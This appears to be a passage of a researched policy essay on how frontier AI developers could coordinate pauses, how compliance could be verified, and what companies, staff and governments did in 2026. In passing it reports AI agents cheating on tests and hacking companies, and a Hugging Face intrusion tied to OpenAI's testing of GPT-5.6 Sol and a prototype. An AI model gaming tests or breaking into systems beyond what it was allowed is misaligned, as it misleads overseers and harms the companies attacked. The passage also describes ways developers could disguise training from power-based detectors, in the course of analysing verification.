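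A developer could also evade the rules by testing one model and releasing another. Alaga and Schuett note that the version of GPT-4 that outsiders audited differed from the one OpenAI released, though they don't suggest that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone. An auditor could compare the tested and released models' answers to secret questions, or ask the company supplying the computers to confirm that their weights have the same digital fingerprint. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a cryptographic method by which a provider commits to a particular model and then proves that each answer came from it. The proof would expose a substitution, but not a flawed original evaluation or another model running elsewhere. Developers also keep updating models after release, so an auditor would have to repeat the tests.

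Some developers might want a pause. A leader that exaggerated a danger to trigger one would have to stop too, but it would keep its lead and might still earn money from older models. A developer that is behind might trigger a pause to catch up. Alaga and Schuett raise this risk for schemes with several auditors, where participants may struggle to agree on a common threshold. They propose transparent evaluations and protection for whistleblowers, reasoning that faking a failure would probably take several teams.

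However, transparency about the tests conflicts with the secrecy that stops developers from training models to pass them. An independent evaluator could reduce this conflict by keeping the questions private until a model fails, then letting a second evaluator repeat the test before other developers pause.

A developer can also obey a pause and still defeat its purpose by saving up improvements. At Anthropic's illustrative rates, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a year. If a 12-month pause stopped only large training runs, the first run after the pause could use nine times as much effective computing power as the last run before it. Capabilities would jump to about where they would have been without a pause, and evaluators would have had no intermediate models to test.

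The remedy is to restrict capabilities research too, but some safety work also makes models more capable. For example, training a model on people's ratings of its answers can make it both safer and more useful. Alaga and Schuett suggest limiting the data and computing power available for safety research during a pause, and capping the capability gains it may produce. The participants would have to define and measure that cap as another threshold.

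### Checking that a training run has stopped

If B announces that it has halted its half-finished run, A needs more than one method to check this before relying on it. It has to establish that B isn't continuing the run on the same chips or on others elsewhere, and isn't using the freed chips for research that will make the next run more powerful.

| Method | What it can show | State in late 2026 |
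|---|---|---|
| Switching off chips under inspection | Nothing is running on them | Possible now, but costly |
| Metering a data centre's power | Whether a large training run is under way | Tested in simulation |
| Measuring the current a chip draws | Whether that chip is training a model | Tested on real hardware at small scale |
| Audited computing records | How a developer divides its computing between uses | Proposal |
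| Staff reports and interviews | What people are working on, and why | Internal reporting channels exist |

Cutting power to chips stops them from training models, but as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out, it also stops them from running valuable or critical services. *The Closing Window* (2026) treats inspected shutdown as a last resort for states that don't trust other forms of monitoring. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), an overview by a self-described non-expert, concludes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres, with inspectors and satellites to confirm it, because the alternatives aren't ready. B is unlikely to agree to a shutdown in response to a competitor's failed test.

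To let B keep serving customers, inspectors need to tell training from inference, the everyday running of a finished model. During training, chips alternate about once a second between intense calculation and a lull while they exchange results, so their power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a meter outside the operator's control that looks for this rhythm. It detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs in five-minute observations, with a 1% false-alarm rate.

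They then simulated eight ways to hide training. Only extreme variation in the amount of work per step evaded the detector. In its strongest form, this hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute observations, but a full day's monitoring still caught at least 87% of the runs. In separate small-scale training experiments, varying the work this way took 93% to 267% more computing power to reach the same result. A developer that cheats would risk detection within days and need much more computing power, which makes cheating less attractive in the game between A and B. But other workloads with a similar rhythm can also set off the detector, and the team had no measurements from a real data centre.

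Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, placed a sensor around the power cable of a GPU, the type of chip used for most AI work, and recorded 23.4 hours of idling, training and inference. The detector learned only from idling and inference, the permitted work, and flagged anything that looked different. It found all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, sensors on every chip in a 10,000-GPU data centre would raise more than 1,100 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to combine or sample the signals. If the operator trains a model while the detector is learning what normal work looks like, the detector can also miss later training without any sign that it is failing.

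Coordinated pausing is harder to verify than a complete halt to training. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, distinguishes confirming that chips run only permitted, finished models from confirming that any training stays within agreed limits. The second is arguably harder technically, and coordinated pausing would often require it, because B is still allowed to train small or unrelated models and to retrain the suspect one to make it safer. A power meter may reveal that B is training something, but not whether the pause allows that training.

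If B moved the run to unmonitored chips, sensors in its known data centres would miss it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests using inspections and suppliers' records to look for hidden sites, but warns that developers are getting better at spreading training across many small sites. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) concludes that finding hidden capacity becomes intractable as developers need smaller facilities to reach a given capability. For now, a frontier run needs enough equipment to leave a trail of purchases and electricity use, so a short pause among known companies is easier to police than a treaty lasting decades.

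The main proposal for tracking the freed chips is to keep records of their use. Dean and Larsen want companies to log every job with its chip-hours, owner, code and data, publish a summary about every two weeks, and have an outside auditor check it. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly any limit short of switching off the chips depends on such records, because a company could otherwise do forbidden work on computers without effective monitoring. Dean and Larsen admit that their basic version would not withstand determined cheating. They estimate that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%, which at a large developer could still hide a good deal of small-scale research.

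People can report what meters and logs don't record, such as whether a "safety" project is really capabilities work or whether managers told a team to prepare for the evaluation. Scher lists 28 ways to check research restrictions, including whistleblowers and reviews of training code, though some of the 28 are not ready to use. Anthropic already lets staff report breaches of its safety policy anonymously and promises to protect them from retaliation, but the reports go to the company itself. With embedded evaluators, reports can reach people outside the company. Both channels depend on somebody knowing about the breach, and a developer that wanted to cheat would tell as few people as possible.

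## Voluntary pausing under public pressure

Under voluntary pausing, each developer sets its own thresholds, chooses what a pause covers and checks its own compliance. A developer tests its model and publishes a short summary of the results before it releases the model or publishes related research. Outside researchers can then raise concerns in what Alaga and Schuett call a "public commentary period". If the concerns are serious, staff, customers, investors or officials may press the developer to pause, but the developer decides whether to pause and for how long. In a slightly stronger version, developers promise in a blog post to pause if any frontier model proves dangerous, but nobody can hold them to it.

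Developers are expected to publish evaluation results before they release a model. Developer A hasn't released its model, so it can keep the failed cyberattack evaluation to itself while its staff go on using the model.

Suppose A publishes anyway, security researchers raise the alarm, and A stops training. Developer B learns of the failure from the news. Critics can urge B to stop too, but they have no test results for its half-trained model, and B can reply that its model is different. Developer C has promised nothing. Alaga and Schuett think even a developer that runs no evaluations might face significant pressure once the public knows others have paused, but C can wait for the attention to pass.

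In the prisoner's dilemma between A and B, public pressure lowers the payoff from continuing. B gains 2 by continuing while A pauses, so the pressure has to lower B's payoff by at least 2 to keep B paused. If the outcry lowers it by 3 at first and this effect halves every month, the effect falls below 2 after about 18 days, and B resumes. The public may also pressure A, which published the embarrassing result, instead of B. A developer can avoid this by not testing or by not publishing its results.

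### What speaks for it

Voluntary pausing is fast because nobody has to negotiate a contract or pass a law. Alaga and Schuett point out that a single incident might cause enough outcry to change what the public expects of developers. Voluntary pausing is also flexible, since a developer can resume quickly if its model turns out to be less dangerous than feared, or take more drastic steps than a contract would have required. The antitrust risk is small as long as developers don't agree with each other on what to do.

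Pressure can also come through hiring, because developers compete for staff. Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had swayed them. Once a few candidates have done so, he writes, other companies become "much more interested" in the practice. This is one chief executive's account of his own company's influence, and the tactic probably works best for practices that require little sacrifice, unlike a long pause.

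Officials can add to the pressure even if they lack the power to order a pause. In September 2026, the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws responded to reports of AI agents cheating on tests and hacking companies. They called this behaviour alarming and "a warning shot to us all" in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026).

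### The 2023 letter and the Seoul commitments

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best public model, for at least six months. No lab paused. Some critics rejected the letter's premise. TIME reports that progressives in the AI community thought talk of an apocalyptic future distracted from the harms AI companies were already causing. Elon Musk signed the letter the same month he incorporated a new AI developer, xAI.

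The letter was a famous public appeal, but on its own it didn't stop training. Its failure is weaker evidence about coordinated pausing, because no developer was under pressure over a particular dangerous model.

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Zhipu AI from China and G42 from the United Arab Emirates, made a more specific promise by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme, not to "develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it couldn't keep the risk below them. Participation was broad for a promise to stop, but each company chose its own thresholds, and none promised to stop if a competitor's model failed a test.

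A dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro showed how hard it is to enforce such promises. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments by making the model available in March without publishing details of its safety testing. Google said it was fulfilling its commitments. The parliamentarians could publicise their complaint, but the commitments gave nobody the authority to decide who was right.

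The most systematic study of compliance covers earlier promises that companies made to the White House in 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani, 2025) scored 16 companies on their public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was little more than half. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A company may score low because it did the work without disclosing it, so the study doesn't prove that promises were broken. Under voluntary pausing, however, outsiders have to rely on disclosure, so a company can't reassure its competitors with work it keeps secret.

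### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still included the company's promise not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

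Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen". Anthropic therefore gave up the promise because it expected a conflict, before it had lost the lead by pausing.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, replaces the old promise with three new promises that depend on competitors. They mostly concern "highly capable" models, broadly those that meet the company's threshold for automated AI research.

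| Situation | What Anthropic promises | What limits the promise |
|---|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay development and deployment as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained | It lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To delay as needed until it matches or exceeds their overall reduction of risk | One competitor that can't make the argument is enough to remove the duty |
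| It has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | It includes no promise to delay |

If A had this policy, failing the cyberattack evaluation wouldn't necessarily require it to pause, because the promises to delay apply to models that can automate or greatly accelerate research. If B had the policy, a failure at A wouldn't by itself require B to do anything. If C had a highly capable model and weak safeguards, A and B would no longer be bound by the second promise.

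The promises to delay probably didn't bind Anthropic in late 2026 either. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that in autumn 2026 the company said it had met its own threshold for AI greatly speeding up its research. But Amodei wrote that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That makes "clear evidence" of a lasting lead hard to get, and the second promise requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to pause in other circumstances, and it says it would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer.

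OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 requires safeguards during development once a model reaches a Critical threshold, whether or not the company plans to release it. The Decoder reports that an internal advisory group makes recommendations, management makes the final decision, and OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI's duty therefore applies unless a competitor's conduct gives it a reason to relax, whereas Anthropic's promises to delay apply only once it has enough evidence about its competitors. Because companies usually know little about their rivals, OpenAI's wording is usually stronger.

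### What OpenAI did in the summer of 2026

OpenAI had to apply its framework within weeks of the Hugging Face incident in July, which involved GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research prototype. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it with its own testing. OpenAI then deactivated and encrypted the prototype and barred its researchers from using it. Several outside experts told Fortune that the episode might have crossed the Critical threshold, at which OpenAI had pledged to pause development until it could build better controls.

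OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes several partial stops:

- Right after the incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It then decided case by case what could resume.
- It paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.
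- It put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it gathered more evidence from smaller ones.
- It determined on 7 August that Astra might have Critical cyber capabilities. Some Astra training and evaluation continued under its strictest security controls, but a significant number of jobs stayed paused until they could meet the same standard.

OpenAI also expanded its monitoring. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff can't determine within 30 minutes whether it is a false alarm, they are supposed to pause the activity. The company estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used by the monitored activity. OpenAI bore the cost of the stops and the new controls although no law required them.

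It is harder to say whether OpenAI kept its promise. It didn't halt all work on Astra, but the framework calls for safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI itself judged when its safeguards met that standard. It was also rewriting the framework, most of which dated to 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI later released versions of Astra to customers.

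The episode fell short of a coordinated pause. OpenAI went public 11 days after its determination about Astra. If B had relied on that announcement, it could have spent those 11 days training a similar model without knowing it had a reason to stop. In its statement, OpenAI also didn't ask other developers to pause.

### The staff letter

On 28 July, about a week after OpenAI disclosed the breach, employees of the leading companies published "Pacing the Frontier". A copy of the signature list made that day has 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, gives 1,224 a day later, and Willison quotes a count of 1,324 by early August.

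Support for the letter varied between companies. One tally on the first evening, quoted by thezvi, found 546 signatories at Anthropic (9.8% of staff), 350 at OpenAI (3.3%) and 199 at Google and DeepMind (1.9%). The percentages are based on employee numbers on LinkedIn. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter.

The letter made no demand of the companies, although it looks like strong pressure from inside them. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Fortune that they didn't want a pause. The letter says each company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", which is close to saying that voluntary pausing won't work.

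The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* collects the main objections. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American labs slowed down. Others suspected established companies of trying to shut out competitors. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote of the signatories: "It is their company. They could just stop." That criticism is unfair to most signatories, since a research engineer can't halt a training run. It is fairer to a chief executive, although other companies could still continue if one stopped.

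### Anthropic's delay, and what others did

Four months later, Anthropic did slow down slightly. In his November essay, Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the delay was not prompted by an incident or a credible concern about one. Anthropic would use the time to protect the models' weights and improve their alignment, and would extend the delay if progress by January fell short.

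Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models. The pause was to last until the filters that detect misuse had improved. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes it as a way for safety and security measures to keep up with development. According to Constantin, Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities to safety and security work, and more than 100 others were following, including several of its most senior capabilities leads.

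If a typical lead is three months, Anthropic's six-week delay gave up nearly half of one. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. By that measure, six weeks of progress was equivalent to about twelve weeks at the earlier pace. But outsiders can't easily tell how much of a delay is a sacrifice, because they don't know when the company would otherwise have been ready to train.

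Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay. The company had been on the stock market for only 11 days and other news may have moved the price, so this is weak evidence that shareholders would tolerate a longer stop. It does suggest that announcing a delay doesn't always frighten investors.

Anthropic also adopted a rule that it must wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at improving future models. Amodei calls the rule an experiment, says the wait may get longer, and has proposed that a law require perhaps 60 to 90 days. The rule addresses the risk that a developer's staff could use a dangerous unreleased model to help build its successor. But it restricts only that use, staff can keep working with the previous model, and the wait ends after a fixed time whether or not the new model has met a safety threshold.

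Anthropic took these steps voluntarily, before any failed evaluation required them. They are evidence that a leading developer will accept some delay, but not that it would stop on the day a rival's model failed a test. Amodei's one promise to stop depends on his own company's judgement. He writes that if Anthropic ever came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely, "we would stop".

There is much less public evidence of other developers stopping work after July. On the day Meta's chief scientist signed the staff letter, Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive, complained that rival labs' discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". Google DeepMind's head had backed a slower pace in September. But the day before Amodei announced the training delay, Constantin reports, the company credited a leap in its Gemini models to self-improvement (AI helping to improve AI), the kind of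 progress Amodei wanted to slow.

### A request to pause cryptography research

In early December 2026, the National Security Agency asked Anthropic and OpenAI to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to a New York Times report summarised by Digg. The companies had already told the government that their models had found weaknesses in cryptography.

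The companies replied in a joint statement on 5 December but didn't announce a pause. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They also said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

The danger and the work to be stopped were both unusually well defined, and the request came from a government agency rather than from activists. Even so, the companies publicly committed to only part of what the agency had reportedly asked for. They may have agreed to more in private, and they had a legitimate reason to keep working, because defenders also need to know about weaknesses. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued against slowing such research because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs. B could make the same argument if A's model failed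 a cyberattack evaluation.

### Dependence on whistleblowers

If A keeps its failed evaluation secret, public pressure can begin only when someone inside the company reveals it. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts of the dismissals in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

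OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job and that he had been told the problem was how he did it. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

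The public record doesn't show which account is right. A company has legitimate secrets, including details of dangerous capabilities, and may dismiss someone who mishandles them. But an employee deciding whether to report a failed test has to guess how the employer will classify the report. Three dismissals could discourage that employee from reporting, whatever the real reason for them.

Even a small change in people's willingness to report can matter. Suppose 50 people at A know about the failed evaluation, and each independently has a 2% chance of reporting it. There is then a 64% chance that at least one does. If each person's chance drops to 0.5%, the overall chance falls to 22%. In the earlier game, the expected penalty for continuing had to be at least 2 to stop A, so the loss of reputation would now have to be about 9 instead of about 3. A could reduce the chance of a report further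 by telling fewer people about the evaluation.

Internal rules can help a little. Anthropic's policy lets staff choose who receives a report of noncompliance, and if the report concerns the officer responsible for the policy, at least one recipient must sit on the company's board. Anthropic also promises that non-disparagement clauses won't stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns. But these rules cover breaches of Anthropic's own policy, which doesn't require the company to pause when a competitor fails a test. An employee who knew that Anthropic was ignoring a competitor's failed test might therefore have no breach to report.

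### Two moratoria that scientists kept

Scientists have twice kept voluntary pauses on dangerous research. In July 1974, eleven scientists led by the biochemist Paul Berg published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter asking colleagues around the world to defer two kinds of experiment. One would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would have joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could multiply in bacteria. By most accounts, researchers complied. The pause lasted about seven months, until participants at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed in February 1975 that most of the work could resume under safety precautions matched to the risk. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder, issued formal guidelines in 1976.

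The second pause concerned H5N1 bird flu. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States had made versions of the virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which raised fears of a human pandemic. On 20 January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced that they would stop work on making the virus more transmissible for 60 days. They later extended the pause until January 2013. Researchers then resumed work in countries that had settled their rules, while those in the US or with American funding were to wait for the US government to settle its own.

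Several of the reasons these pauses held don't apply to AI. Some of the people who called for them led the research themselves. Two of Berg's co-signatories, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, had helped invent the technique, whereas most of those who signed the 2023 AI letter had no say over a frontier training run. Both fields were also small, and much of the work depended on public money. A laboratory that ignored the pause risked its NIH grants as well as its reputation, even before the NIH wrote any rules. AI companies get their money from investors and customers, who have no comparable reason to insist on a pause.

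The scientists also gave up less than a frontier AI developer would. They deferred a few kinds of experiment and could carry on with the rest of their work. In 1974 there was also no genetic engineering industry for a rival to capture. Boyer co-founded Genentech in 1976. A frontier developer that stops training may lose customers and a lead worth billions of dollars.

The planned length of the pauses mattered too. Berg's group called for a conference early the following year, and the flu researchers first committed to only 60 days, so laboratories could join without fearing that they had stopped for good. OpenAI's two-week stop and Anthropic's six-week delay were also short enough for a company to bear alone. A voluntary pause is harder to sustain when nobody knows how to make a dangerous model safe. The flu researchers extended their pause several times over before their governments had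 finished writing rules, and unlike AI companies, they were not competing to sell a product.

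## A binding agreement among developers

Frontier developers have more to gain from cheating than the flu researchers did. Alaga and Schuett's second design, the pausing agreement, therefore makes the promise to pause legally binding. In the running example, Developers A and B sign a contract, but Developer C does not.

### The clauses

Alaga and Schuett outline the contract, but a working version would need much more detail. Besides outside evaluations, mutual monitoring and contractual penalties, their outline includes an independent arbitrator, such as a panel of experts, to settle disputes.

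The evaluation clause would require A to have every frontier model tested at fixed points during training and again before release. A would choose and pay the evaluator, which would give it a reason to look for a lenient one. The contract could prevent this by listing acceptable evaluators and specifying the tests in advance.

Once the evaluator reports that A's model has taken over the simulated network, A might have 24 hours to notify B. The notice has to describe the dangerous ability and the model well enough for B to identify which of its own models are similar, without explaining how to carry out the attack. A could easily break this clause, because B can't complain if it doesn't know a notice was due. One remedy is to have the evaluator send B a copy. Another is to make A's executives sign a monthly statement that no model has failed, so that they would have to lie in writing to hide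 a failure.

Both developers then stop the work that the contract covers, which for B means halting a half-finished training run. B should have to pause even while it disputes that its model is similar to A's, because otherwise it could finish the run during a long dispute. Arbitration can be quick. Under the rules of the International Chamber of Commerce, an emergency arbitrator normally has 15 days to make an order after receiving the file. If the arbitrator sided with B, the unnecessary pause would have delayed its run by about two weeks.

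Monitoring is awkward because neither company wants a rival's staff looking through its training code. The companies would probably exchange computing records or send outside inspectors instead. Even then, A could sell a customer private access to the dangerous model under a confidential contract, and B might never find out.

A and B could also both decide to continue. The parties to a contract can amend it or overlook each other's breaches, and members of the public normally can't sue, because they aren't parties. The contract could give a public body or a nonprofit its own right to enforce the pause, though A and B would have to agree to that before either knew whose model would fail.

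The developers decide together when work can resume. If the decision has to be unanimous, B can hold back A's model for longer than safety requires. If a majority is enough, several developers with expensive idle chips can outvote a cautious one. Alaga and Schuett add that a vote among competitors may raise antitrust concerns. It might be better for the evaluator to certify that a model has reached the safety threshold, and for any developer that disagrees to go to arbitration.

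Alaga and Schuett don't say in their sketch how a developer could leave the agreement. If a party can leave on 30 days' notice, the others can't count on any pause lasting longer than 30 days. The contract could bar developers from leaving during a pause, or keep their duties in force for a year after they leave. But A and B will also want a way out if C trains a comparable model. A clause that released them as soon as C caught up would let C, which hasn't signed the agreement, end the pause. A narrower clause could let them resume only the work needed to defend against C's model.

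### Paying to break the contract

Alaga and Schuett point out that in many jurisdictions it is hard or impossible to force a party to comply, so a developer could keep working and pay the contractual fine. They expect this to severely damage the developer's reputation.

In the United States, England and other common-law countries, the usual remedy for a broken contract is damages, a sum meant to put the injured party in the position it would have been in if the other side had performed. Courts order performance only when money is an inadequate substitute, partly because the injured party can usually buy a replacement and partly because judges don't want to supervise a business. Some economists also defend "efficient breach", the idea that a company should be free to break a contract if it compensates the other side for its loss and still comes out ahead.

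That reasoning works better for a late delivery of steel than for a pause. B would have to prove how much profit it lost because A trained a model for three extra months. Most of the potential harm would fall on people outside the contract, so the damages could be tiny compared with the danger.

A pause is largely a promise not to do something. Common-law courts enforce such promises more readily than promises to act, because a judge can forbid a training run without having to manage it. A company that defies the order risks punishment for contempt of court. German law treats performance as the normal remedy, but it caps the fine for defying such an order at €250,000 per breach. The court can also order detention. In any country, B has to discover the breach and reach a judge before A finishes training.

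The parties can also fix a penalty in advance. Suppose A earns $40 billion a year and would gain $3 billion by working through a three-month pause. A penalty of $100 million is less than one day's revenue. If B has a 50% chance of detecting the breach, the penalty has to be at least $6 billion, or 15% of A's annual revenue, for the expected cost to match the gain. Setting the penalty as a percentage of revenue lets it grow with the company and makes it similarly painful for large and small developers.

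A court might refuse to enforce such a penalty. American courts generally uphold an agreed sum only if it is reasonable in light of the expected or actual loss. Otherwise they treat it as an unenforceable penalty and award whatever damages the injured party can prove. English courts have been more flexible since a UK Supreme Court decision in 2015, and ask whether the sum is out of all proportion to the injured party's legitimate interest in having the contract performed. A developer could cite its strong interest in preventing a catastrophe, but that argument would be new in a dispute over AI training.

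A bond would deal with delay and insolvency. A and B would each deposit money with a bank, or have the bank guarantee it, and the bank would pay out when the arbitrators certified a breach, so nobody would have to chase A through the courts for years. But tying up $6 billion at 5% interest costs $300 million a year, which might keep smaller developers out. Paying the forfeited money to B would also give B a reason to invent breaches, while paying it to a fund for safety research would give B less reason to look for them. Courts may also strike down an excessive forfeiture, as they would an excessive penalty.

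A might break the pause and forfeit even a large bond if its lead became valuable enough. The contract therefore also needs a way to stop the work. A could authorise its cloud provider in advance to suspend a training run on the arbitrators' instructions, though this wouldn't work if A owned its data centres.

### Pausing as a condition of membership

Developers could each sign the same terms with an industry body instead of signing a contract with one another. Alaga and Schuett suggest the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Every member would have to tell the Forum when one of its models failed an evaluation, and pause when the Forum reported a failure at another member. The Forum wouldn't test any models itself.

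In the example, A would notify the Forum, the Forum would notify B, and the two competitors wouldn't need to deal with each other. Alaga and Schuett think this would avoid the antitrust problem, although they stress that they aren't antitrust experts. Other developers could join later without reopening the negotiations.

The obvious sanction is expulsion, but an expelled developer would no longer be bound to pause. The threat of expulsion would work only if membership provides something the developer can't easily do without. Members also pay for the Forum and sit on its board, so the Forum would have to punish one of its funders.

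In 2023, Alaga and Schuett urged the Forum's four founders to require members to commit to a pause. The Forum has announced no such requirement. Its members, who now include Amazon and Meta, have agreed to share information. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, describes the arrangement as voluntary and notes that very few details of how it works are public. Felstead also lists an agreement to pause among the ways labs could collaborate.

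The Forum announced the information-sharing agreement in March 2025 and said it covered vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern". The last category comes close to the notice that A owes B under a pausing agreement. But A can choose whether to share the information, and B can keep training after it receives the warning. Fortune reports that members don't share unreleased models with one another, and that Elon Musk's xAI, now called SpaceXAI, isn't a member. The members may have made other promises in private, but there is no public evidence that any of them has a duty to pause.

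### What the developers agreed in September 2026

The leading developers came closest to a joint commitment after Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September 2026. Amodei thought that slowing down had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the risks. Now, he argued, an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong. His plan has three steps:

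1. Each frontier company gives embedded evaluators continuing access to its work. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei said that some of this coordination would be legally difficult and would need government support.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

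Of these steps, the second resembles a pausing agreement. The third is a matter for governments, and ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Amodei ranked the possible deals by difficulty. He thought a ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, was the most feasible. He thought joint testing before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself harder still.

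Musk, Altman and Hassabis replied the same day. Berkowitz reports that Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour after the essay appeared. Altman agreed with Amodei that "we need to pace the frontier". That evening, Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed "working through". The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* (2026) adds that Altman promised to give independent evaluators employee-like access, the most concrete commitment in the three replies. None of the reported replies committed a company to stopping or slowing any particular work.

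Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that Altman also said OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before starting. On 15 September, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. In Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), Lehane cites the airline industry as a precedent for competitors helping one another with safety.

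OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning an AI standards body. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) traces the idea to Hassabis, who wanted a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. It would test the most powerful models before release and be funded mostly by the industry. Under Hassabis's July proposal, the federal government would oversee the body, and its voluntary reviews could eventually become binding rules, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). But the three companies are going ahead without government oversight and hope to launch the body by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

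That takes away much of what makes FINRA effective. FINRA can fine brokers or bar them from the industry because federal law requires most brokerage firms that deal with the public to join, and a government agency supervises it. An AI developer that disliked a ruling from a purely private body could leave, and others may refuse to join. The Straits Times also quotes Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian developer Cohere, who accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety and said the dispute was over who writes the rules.

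A court can enforce an agreement only if the parties meant to bind themselves and made the terms definite enough to apply. The September statements fail that test, even though four consumers are suing the companies on the theory that the statements amount to an illegal agreement (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). Suppose A and B had exchanged the same statements, and A's model then failed its cyberattack evaluation. A would have no duty to tell B, and if B found out and kept training, A would have no claim against it.

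The companies went a little further on 29 September, when six of them signed a White House accord. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a four-point plan centred on independent audits and internal controls. The signatories included Meta and SpaceXAI, so participation was broader than in the talks among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. But *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the commitments as voluntary, and the signatories cannot enforce a "morally binding" promise against one another.

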